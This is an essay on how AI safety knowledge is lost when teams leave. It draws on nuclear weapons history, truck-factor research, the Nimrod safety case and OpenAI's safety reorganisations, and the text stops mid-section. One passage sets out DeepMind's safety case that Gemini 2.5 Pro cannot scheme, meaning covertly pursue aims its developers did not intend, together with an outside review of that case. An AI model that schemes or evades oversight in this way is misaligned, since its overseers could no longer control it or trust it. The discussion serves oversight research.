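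The designers had reasons to exaggerate how hard they would be to replace. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, and an elite whose jobs are under threat may well say nobody else could do them. But the interviews also include a story that reflects badly on the laboratories. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. During the pause, staff came to rely on and trust their computer programs more, especially as senior people left. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left," one interviewee said. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how radioactive decay affected some weapons, which cast doubt on many others.

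A team that inherits a set of automated safety tests could make the same mistake. The people who wrote the tests know which ones are unreliable, and after they leave, passing results may look more convincing than before. The AI team has a great advantage over the weapons laboratories because it can test the real system whenever it likes.

### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is a material in some American nuclear warheads whose composition and purpose remain secret. The US Department of Energy decided in the early 1990s to stop making it and dismantle the plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department that now manages the warheads, later needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. According to a Los Alamos journal account cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret Nobody Can*,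 the NNSA had lost almost all its institutional knowledge of the material by 2000, when the decision was made to restart production.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA spent $69 million on Fogbank production problems and that the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. NNSA had known that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material, so it planned to build the new plant early enough to leave time for mistakes, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA didn't use the pilot plant as planned and left the substitute until a late stage.

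GAO stated that there were few records of the Fogbank process from the 1980s and that almost all the experts had retired or left. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA insisted that it had never lost the recipe, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. It said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center itself blamed bad management and thought it wrong to read GAO's report as evidence of missing expertise.

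These explanations are compatible. The departures made production difficult, and NNSA then neglected its plan for dealing with this. Better managers might have spent less, so the $69 million may overstate the cost of the lost knowledge. People can also have a recipe and still be unable to follow it, as Collins found with the laser, so NNSA's denial is weak evidence.

### Counting the people a project can't lose

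In 1994, someone posted an imaginary announcement to the mailing list of the programming language Python, reporting the unexpected death of its creator, Guido van Rossum. The author worked for an American government institute and had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on one man. Programmers now call this number the truck factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. (The truck in question runs them over.)

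Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, devised a way to estimate it from a project's history of changes. They first work out who knows each file well enough to maintain it. Every developer who has worked on a file gets a score for it, called the degree of authorship:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number that everyone else has made. Creating the file raises the score a lot, and other people's changes gradually reduce it. The researchers then rescale the scores so that the highest on each file is 1. A developer counts as an author of the file if the rescaled score is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293.

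Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it five times, and Ben then changes it 20 times. Ana's authorship score is about 4.2 and Ben's is about 6.0. Divided by Ben's score, hers is about 0.71, which is too low for her to count as an author. Only Ben now counts as the file's author, even though Ana created it.

The program removes the developer who is an author of the most files, checks how many files still have an author, and repeats this until fewer than half do. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. In an invented project of 100 files, Ana is the only author of 45, Ben of 30, Chloe of 15 and Dev of 10.

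| Step | Files that still have an author | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | Remove Ana |
| After Ana | 55 | Remove Ben |
| After Ben | 25 | Stop, with a truck factor of 2 |

If Chloe had worked enough on 15 of Ana's files to count as an author, and Dev had done the same on another 20, Ana's departure would leave only 10 files without an author. The truck factor would rise to 3 without the project hiring anyone.

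Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They estimated a truck factor of 1 for 34% of the projects and 2 for another 31%. The Linux operating system had the highest, at 57.

The researchers then asked the projects' developers whether they agreed, and got usable replies from 62 projects. Most accepted that the program had identified the main authors, but developers from only 30 projects agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Those from 27 disagreed, and the rest gave unclear answers. The estimates also depend on what the researchers counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 when they included thousands of small installation recipes that outsiders had contributed, and 2 without them.

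An AI company could run this program on its own code, and a result of 1 for its safety tests would be a useful warning. A high result would offer limited reassurance, because the method gives every file equal weight and can't detect knowledge that nobody recorded in a file. One developer told the researchers that no automatic system could account for lost institutional memory unless all of a project's communication was public. A company can also lose knowledge when nobody leaves. Another developer said that if code is old enough, even its author has to approach it "with essentially fresh eyes".

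### Scoring a post before it is empty

Nuclear plants use a simpler calculation that needs no code. They multiply the likelihood that a person will leave by the importance of that person's post, and start with the posts that score highest.

Suppose a plant scores each employee from 1 to 5 on how likely they are to leave and how important their post is, then multiplies the two scores. A specialist who plans to retire within the year and is the only person who understands an old cooling system gets 5 on both, for a total of 25. A clerk who is also retiring, but whose work several colleagues can do, might get 5 for likelihood and 1 for importance, for a total of 5. The plant should therefore give the specialist an apprentice immediately and can replace the clerk later.

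Multiplying would give a younger engineer who has equally rare knowledge but seems settled a score of 1 × 5 = 5, the same as the clerk. That weakness may be tolerable when most departures are retirements, which a manager can foresee. The method would work badly at an AI laboratory, where people leave to join rivals or start their own companies. Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, and their ages would have done little to predict it. An AI company would do better to assume that anyone might leave within months and to rank posts by importance alone.

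### What an AI team takes with it

The knowledge that leaves with an AI team includes design rationale, meaning the reasons the team built and tested a system as it did, and the options it rejected. Suppose a company promises to restrict a model if it scores above 60% on a test of dangerous biology. The 60% limit is on file, but the people who set it know whether they chose it because human experts score 60%, because they wanted a margin after some of the questions had leaked, or because a stricter limit would have delayed a launch. If the next model scores 58% on a slightly different test, their successors need to know that reason.

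The people who take over a system also need to know how hard the evaluators tried. A low score can mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. The original team remembers whether it spent an afternoon or a month on the test, whether it let the model use tools, and whether it trained the model not to refuse before asking the dangerous questions. If the report gives only the score, someone who later receives a finding that the model has the ability will have trouble telling whether the model has changed or the test was always too weak to detect it.

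Decisions about data are easy to lose because they leave no record in the finished product. If a team removed papers on dangerous viruses before training, a successor who adds new scientific papers could undo the safeguard without knowing it existed. Lessons from failed training runs are also easy to lose, since the company doesn't release the models they produced. The old team may have tried to stop a model from giving advice on poisons and found that it also stopped answering ordinary questions about medicines. A new team that receives a finding about poisons may spend weeks rediscovering this.

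Most of these things are not tacit in Polanyi's strict sense, because the team could have written them down. It may not have done so because it was busy, or because everyone in the room already knew. The rest is closer to the bomb designers' judgement, such as a tester's feeling that a result is too good and something must be wrong with the test. The company can recover the first kind of knowledge with a form and a deadline, but to pass on the judgement it needs the old and new testers to work together for a while before the old ones leave.

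### What the builders never knew

People can also blame departures for gaps in knowledge that were there from the start. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can simply read the behaviour from them. The people who trained a chatbot may be able to say what data they used and which tests they ran, but they usually can't say why it answered a particular question badly or what it would do with a request that nobody has tried.

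Bomb designers also had gaps in their understanding, though smaller ones. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a computer program would sometimes predict an explosion correctly "but you didn't know why". Another source said that documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical weapon, because the laboratories had never known every detail that might matter.

A company that can't answer a question about its system may have lost the answer or never had it. To tell which, it can ask whether the original team could have answered the question on its last day at work. If so, the company should call its former staff or search their files. If not, it needs new tests, and its new staff start only slightly behind the old ones, who would have had a better idea of where to look. A company that tells a regulator "the people who knew have left" should have to show that someone on the original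 team knew the answer.

### When the builder was partly a machine

Naur assumed that the people who write a program come to understand it. That assumption fails if an AI model writes the code and an engineer accepts it without understanding how it works. The program might then be dead in his sense on the day it goes into service, even though nobody has left.

The original truck factor formula gives an engineer credit for every change made under her name. If she creates a file and changes it five times, and nobody else touches it, she scores about 5.2, whether she typed every line herself or pasted it from a chatbot. A project could therefore have a respectable truck factor even if nobody understood its code. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* investigates this problem with a version of the truck factor program that uses a different measure of who knows each file.

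An engineer who questions, breaks and repairs code that a model has written may come to understand it as well as she would a colleague's work. She can also ask the model to explain the code. But unless the company has kept a record of the original session, the model has only the code to go on, so it may give plausible reasons that played no part in the writing. If the company does keep the instructions and replies, it will have a fuller written account than human programmers usually leave of their conversations, but it will still need people who have read that account.

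When a safety finding involves a piece of code, it makes sense to ask who can explain the code now, because its author may be a model that the company has since withdrawn, or an engineer who remembers little beyond approving it.

### Projects that recovered

A software project can often survive the loss of its main author, and Avelino and colleagues found two that had. The developer who wrote most of a program called Metrics had left about a year earlier, and some problems went unsolved for a long time before another developer offered to take over. Homebrew-cask, a relative of Homebrew, lost its main author without trouble, which a developer there credited to thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. When the researchers asked developers what would soften such a loss, documentation was by far the most common answer. This suggests that Naur undervalued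 documents, but it doesn't refute him, because Homebrew-cask had people as well as documents.

Breaks and departures are common in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. *Myth* (2024), whose title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for these projects, cites research on 18 of them in which every core developer took at least one break, and 45% stopped contributing entirely for at least a year. But PocketHub, a phone app that GitHub created and then stopped maintaining, was almost inactive when Avelino and colleagues looked at it, with three people working on it in their spare time. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) found that even popular projects may fail to attract new contributors after their main developers leave. It suggests that successors need time, technical and social skills, and familiarity with the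 field, and that few people have all of these. Some developers told the researchers that the danger was smaller when a company was paying for the work.

Volunteers can read an open-source program before deciding to take it over. An AI company can pay new maintainers, but it has to recruit them from people who have never seen the inside of its model. Some will have built similar models elsewhere, which should help a good deal.

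The history of nuclear weapons suggests that lost knowledge is easier to recover than the designers' interviews imply. Most countries that built the bomb after the United States had little personal contact with earlier programmes, yet their first tests all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against their argument, but reply that these countries had to work out a great deal again for themselves, even when they began by trying to copy an American design, and that this took several years and design teams of several hundred people or more. These countries also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which kept them from giving up, and they could draw on related industries such as nuclear power.

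Unlike any of these successors, an AI team can keep an exact copy of the system. NNSA had to make Fogbank again, and a bomb designer could explode each bomb only once. A new AI team can ask the same model the same question a thousand times, and so recover much of what the old team knew about its behaviour. It can't learn that way why the builders chose a threshold or which data they removed.

Naur advised discarding a program whose original team had gone and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than reviving the old program. A company that did this with a large AI model would have to pay for the training again. The result would be a different model, and someone would have to test its behaviour from the beginning.

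## What a written safety record can pass on

A team that takes over an AI model can seldom follow Naur's advice and start again, so it has to work with the model and the documents that the old team left. These documents may be of six kinds. Technical documentation describes how the developer built the model. The Model Report, which goes to the EU's AI Office, sets out the model's risks and safeguards. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A changelog lists the differences between versions, and an incident log lists what has gone wrong.

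| Document | What a newcomer can do with it | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Find out what the system consists of and how the parts fit together | Why the team chose this design, and what it tried first |
| Model Report | See how the team tested the model and why it accepted the risks | Disagreements inside the company before it approved the report |
| System card | Check what the company told the public | Details the company thinks too secret or too dangerous to publish |
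| Safety case | Trace a conclusion back to the tests behind it | Dangers that its authors never thought of |
| Changelog | Match a strange result to the version that produced it | Changes that seemed too small to record |
| Incident log | See whether a problem has happened before and what stopped it | Bad test results that hurt nobody |

The Model Report is probably the most useful to a successor. Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the developer to describe how it ran and scored each relevant test and how it tried to draw out the model's abilities. The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of test inputs and the model's outputs. Someone who reads five answers may notice that the model answered a different question from the one it was given, which a score of 12% would not reveal.

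Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe every version on the market and how their safeguards differ, which should make it harder to lose track of a change, as General Motors did with its switch. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to list the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. A builder who writes this list carefully can warn her successor about what she was unsure of.

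### How long the record lasts

A developer that signs the Code must add a changelog to every updated Model Report, with a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the report changed. If it deliberately changes a model, it must finish reassessing the risks and updating the report before it releases the change. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. The six-month rule stops applying once a model is no longer among the company's most capable, and by then its builders are likely to be working on something else.

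Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards, and of how it fits into larger systems, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If a developer released a model in January 2026 and finished its file on an incident in April 2027, it could destroy that file in April 2032 but would have to keep the technical descriptions until January 2036. A newcomer who arrived between those dates could read how the company tested the model but might find no record of the incident.

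Measure 10.1 also covers the "key decisions" in assessing and reducing risk, and the justifications for some of the methods the company chose. This is the design rationale that departing staff are most likely to take with them. But the ten-year period comes directly after the list of technical descriptions, and the Code sets no separate period for the decisions. Signatories also don't have to keep these records in one place, and may compile them when the AI Office asks. That saves work while the people who made the decisions are still there, but after they leave, somebody has to search old messages for the reason behind a threshold, which may never have been written down.

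Other developers have documentation duties too. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the technical documentation that the AI Act, with one exception, requires from providers of general-purpose models, however capable those models are. Under the Act, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 18 AI Act*, providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation and quality management records available to the authorities for ten years.

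### What happens when one step of a safety case fails

Most of these documents describe a system. A safety case also has to explain why the facts show that the system is safe, which makes it easier for a newcomer to see where that explanation might be wrong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence consists of test results and other facts that people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

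Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument had two steps:

1. A model would need two abilities to cause severe harm in this way. It would have to match the best humans at acting undetected (stealth), and it would have to understand its own circumstances well enough (situational awareness).
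2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported the first step with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests of each ability.

If a new test finds much more situational awareness than the old ones did, the second step still holds, because the model's lack of stealth is enough on its own. But the conclusion now has one set of tests supporting it instead of two, and a manager who asks only whether it still holds won't notice the change.

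A finding that a model could do severe harm without stealth would be far more damaging. It would invalidate the first step, so neither set of tests would show that the model was safe, even if every result was correct. Engineers call a reason for doubting a step in a safety case a "defeater".

Who must revise the case depends on which part has failed. Testers can replace a faulty result. If the argument is wrong, the company needs people who understand how the harm could occur. If the claim has to be narrowed, the executive who approved the model's use based on the old claim has to decide again. These people may work in different teams, particularly after a reorganisation, and a tester who corrects a score may not know that an executive relied on it. The Code leaves the company to work out who revises which step.

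Large safety cases are hard to keep consistent in any industry. *Safety Case Development* warns that the volume of detailed analysis can obscure the main argument. The evidence is usually in other documents, and without good software, only rigorous human review can keep the links between the documents consistent.

AI makes this harder. Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional safety case stays largely stable until the next design change, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. A supplier may also change its model without telling a company that has built a product on it. That company then has to revise its safety case for a change it didn't make and may not know about.

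### Reading a safety case without its authors

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to judge DeepMind's case from outside the company. Six reviewers from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but they otherwise had little contact with the company. This put them in much the same position as a successor who inherits a safety case and can't reach the people who wrote it.

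Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns, so that they wouldn't all adopt the same view. Together they then checked the logic, weighed the evidence and worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate.

The reviewers had trouble answering basic questions about DeepMind's safety case. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy the model or had written it only as research. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They didn't know whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included the tools and memory it might use. The case covered "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether that meant a few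 research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They had no access to any underlying hazard analysis, if there was one, and found no explanation of why the doubts DeepMind itself had listed were acceptable.

The DeepMind staff who wrote the case could presumably have answered most of these questions in an afternoon. They knew what they meant by "internal deployment" and may not have realised that a reader wouldn't. None of the questions requires tacit knowledge of the kind that bomb designers had.

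More time with the authors would not have settled all of the reviewers' doubts. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They also disputed DeepMind's starting premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this and offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

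The second example is weaker than it looks, because $460 million is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both examples were accidents, so nobody was trying to hide anything. But they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage before anybody reacts, and a model that needed only one such change might not need much stealth.

The reviewers' third counter-case was that DeepMind had offered evidence about its product but had not shown that the company's own processes were good enough to keep the product safe. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require both kinds of assurance, and the reviewers thought that tests of a model at one moment couldn't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. The missing evidence about processes matters a great deal when staff leave, because a test result from March still describes that version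 in September but doesn't show whether anyone at the company still monitors the model or has the authority to stop it.

The reviewers say they applied the standard suited to a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the document only as research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing it and found it more explicit than most public justifications for deploying the most capable models. If they are right, a newcomer would probably have even more trouble with other developers' published documents.

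### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the previous year. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an independent inquiry and published the results as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's summary. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe in the aircraft's hot-air system. The manufacturer had fitted the first part of that system in about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 added to the danger. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the risk and prevented the loss.

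The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fatal fire risk was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, failed to read the reports carefully. In the third phase, it classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

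Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. So the people who had the document didn't read it properly, and it hadn't reached the crews and engineers who might have acted on a warning.

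BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its failings in the work and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). But Haddon-Cave also blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A chapter of *The Nimrod Review* records that a review team warned of low staffing and declining experience in 1998. The ministry then went through years of cuts and reorganisation.

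The Nimrod safety case covered design decisions that other people had made decades earlier. Haddon-Cave complains that safety cases for old aircraft were often "archaeological" exercises in which consultants dug up design documents and ignored the effects of age. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that it is counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that the original designers should have written. They advised looking for the hazards the system has now, asking what controls each one, and fixing the controls that aren't good enough. An AI team that inherits a model without a proper safety case would do well to follow this advice, since it can test the model today but can only guess at what its predecessors would have argued.

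Someone who inspected the right part of the Nimrod could have seen that fuel might reach a hot pipe and that there was no system to put out a fire. An engineer can't find an AI model's dangerous ability by looking at its weights in the same way, so a newcomer depends more on the old team's tests and on running new ones. An AI company also won't have 30 years of safe operation to reassure it, though a few weeks in which millions of people use a chatbot without obvious trouble might have the same effect.

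Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by the regulator and the armed services, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases", because authors who set out to show that something is safe tend to succeed. UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

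His advice to bring the work in-house is harder to apply to AI. The Ministry of Defence could take the job back from the manufacturer, but an AI developer is the manufacturer and often uses the model too. Barrett and colleagues also think an organisation should write its own safety case and take responsibility for it. But they want outsiders to review the case, because developers tend to look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs and have an interest in the result. QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check on the Nimrod safety case. Such a review protects people only if the reviewers read the documents and can refuse to approve them.

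### Software for keeping a safety case alive

Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, propose three connected tools for keeping AI safety cases up to date. Developers would use a "builder" to assemble the case, starting with their risk assessment results. The builder would add new results as developers tested and monitored the system, and keep track of which risk each safeguard was meant to control. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would use a "validator" to check whether a case was complete and consistent, whether its evidence was authentic and whether the safeguards still worked. A "registry" would store approved versions so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes.

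This would deal with some of the problems a successor faces. The builder could show her that a conclusion depended on a test that somebody had just rerun, and the registry would have a copy of last year's safety case even if the company had lost its own. The software might also have flagged that BAE had left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards open, which three organisations overlooked or concealed.

Automatic updating would help less with the safety case's argument. Software can replace an old score with a new one, but somebody still has to decide whether the new score is low enough and whether the test measures the right thing. Automatic updates could even make a neglected safety case look well maintained, because the date at the top would always be recent. Validators could also end up checking the process rather than the substance, as Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended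 to do. A former railway inspector made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that audits "tended to chase paper trails".

### A record of one decision

A company can record why it made a decision without new software. The following record covers a single safety finding about Larch 2.1, a fictional chatbot.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
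| Finding | When parents ask how much liquid paracetamol to give a child, Larch 2.1 sometimes mistakes a weight in pounds for one in kilograms. A hospital pharmacist reported this on 3 March. |
| Evidence | The safety team asked 200 versions of the question. In 46 answers, the model used the wrong unit and gave about 2.2 times the correct dose. The questions, the answers and a copy of the exact model version are in file 417. |
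| Responsible post | Head of Model Safety |
| Decision | From 5 March, a filter stops the model from giving doses for children and refers parents to a pharmacist. |
| Reasons | An overdose could seriously injure a child. Engineers built the filter in two days, and retraining would take about six weeks. |
| Rejected options | Withdraw the model: its other answers about medicines passed the team's checks. Wait for retraining: parents would get wrong doses for another six weeks. Add a warning: in a trial, the wrong dose still appeared above it. |
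| Assumptions that would reopen the decision | Users write in English, the only language in which the team tested the filter. Customers can't switch the filter off. It catches at least 98% of questions about children's doses (it caught 394 out of 400 in testing). |
| Review date | 5 June, or before the next version if that is sooner |
| Successor's acceptance | 14 May: the new Head of Model Safety has read the file, repeated the test and accepted responsibility. She has moved the review to 20 May because the company plans to launch Larch in Spanish on 1 June. |

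The entry in Larch's system card might be "We have improved the safety of answers about children's medicines." That is true and may be enough for most of the public. If the new head of safety had nothing else, she wouldn't know that the improvement was a filter or that nobody had tried it in Spanish. The launch could then go ahead, and parents could get the wrong doses again. She might also get complaints from parents whose questions the chatbot refused to answer, and remove the filter because she saw no reason for it.

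The full record would also help her remove the filter safely. If the next version of Larch gets the units right in all 200 questions, she can consider letting it give doses again. Without the record, a cautious successor might keep the filter for years because nobody dared to remove it.

The Code already requires signatories to record much of this. Measure 7.2 covers the reasons for accepting a risk and the conditions that would undermine them, Measure 8.1 covers who is responsible, and Measure 10.1 covers key decisions. None of the three specifically requires a list of rejected options or a successor's acceptance, but a company could add both with little extra work.

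An organization couldn't write a full record of every complaint, and shouldn't try, because the serious findings would get lost among the trivial ones. It could reserve full records for decisions to restrict a model and decisions to leave a serious finding uncorrected. The second kind needs a record more, because it leaves no filter or new version for a successor to discover.

Company lawyers may reasonably object that a list of rejected options would look terrible in court if one of those options would have saved a life. That risk may tempt staff to write entries as vague as the one in the system card. But a signatory has to be able to show the AI Office its key decisions, so it can't avoid the problem by writing nothing down.

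The last entry is the easiest to fake. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod work too, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer understood the file. The new head of safety at least had to repeat the safety team's test before accepting responsibility, so if she couldn't get it to work, she would find out while there was still someone to ask.

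## How responsibility passes when a safety team is dissolved or its head leaves

In the Larch example, the new Head of Model Safety could accept the file because the company had kept the post and filled it. Companies also abolish posts, merge teams and divide one team's work among several others. A successor then has to find out which parts of the old job are hers, and some parts may belong to nobody. OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since 2024, and reporters have traced where much of the work went.

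### Where OpenAI's safety work went

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its wider research, as Fortune (2024) reported. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the scientific leadership of alignment research, but he left for Anthropic, a rival, that August. Public accounts of the closure don't show who became responsible for keeping the promise of computing power.

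The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that could match people at most kinds of work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and the team broke up. Its economics research went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say how the company was reassigning the other staff, according to Fortune (2024). Outsiders could not tell who would now warn the company that it wasn't ready.

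A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months. OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that it had given the members other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He was the obvious person to ask about the team's unfinished work, but in July he told colleagues he was leaving too.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the same week. Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, saw a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Her title changed from vice-president of research to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under her. Of all these changes, this one has the clearest succession on the public record, with a named successor who knew the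 work and a named manager. The record doesn't show which open findings or promises Heidecke passed on, though OpenAI may well have an internal file that does.

Public accounts conflict over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which it set up in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The company called the change "streamlining", according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson then denied the report, telling ETV Bharat and The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026; *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology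 and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as "our head of safety" without the word "interim".

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. The Next Web notes that the Financial Times also described senior staff in existing teams taking charge of biological and cyber risks, which OpenAI doesn't dispute. They disagree about whether these people still make up a team. The article's original criticism was that no single team had an overview any more. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain has that overview, which considerably weakens the criticism. But OpenAI did not name the three research leaders, so an outsider with a finding about biological weapons could identify the responsible leader's boss but not the leader.

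Preparedness had also changed hands often before this. Aleksander Madry led it until mid-2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to healthcare applications. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the job for about five months. He has stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI, so Jain can at least ask him to clarify what he meant.

### What has happened since

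Madry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, left the company in May 2026 and announced in October that he was coming back. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), he had wanted to work on making AI useful but came to think that safety had to become a central priority. He isn't returning to his old job. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), asked him back to work on how fast AI is advancing and what that should mean for the company's strategy. Still, OpenAI can again ask him why the Preparedness team made its early choices.

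Other people left on worse terms. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of giving an outside researcher information about the design of its models. The three had been warning colleagues that new designs might make models harder to understand. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal, which reported the firings in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, a company can't expect much of a handover from people it has fired.

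OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's current procedure. A model needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, "may" review these decisions. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, oversees them. In 2025 OpenAI said that the advisory group's leader would serve one-year terms, to balance continuity with fresh views. Sandhini Agarwal, who then chaired the group, left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

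The board committee has outlasted AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and two heads of safety systems. OpenAI made it independent in September 2024 and removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, from it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to the committee. He comes close to what Thompson wanted in an overseer, since he knows the company from the inside and has been away for years. But a board committee meets only from time to time and can't run tests, so it can hold the staff to their promises only if somebody tells it that a promise is at risk.

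### A warning that stayed with one team

OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows how a finding can fail to pass between people who all still work for the same company.

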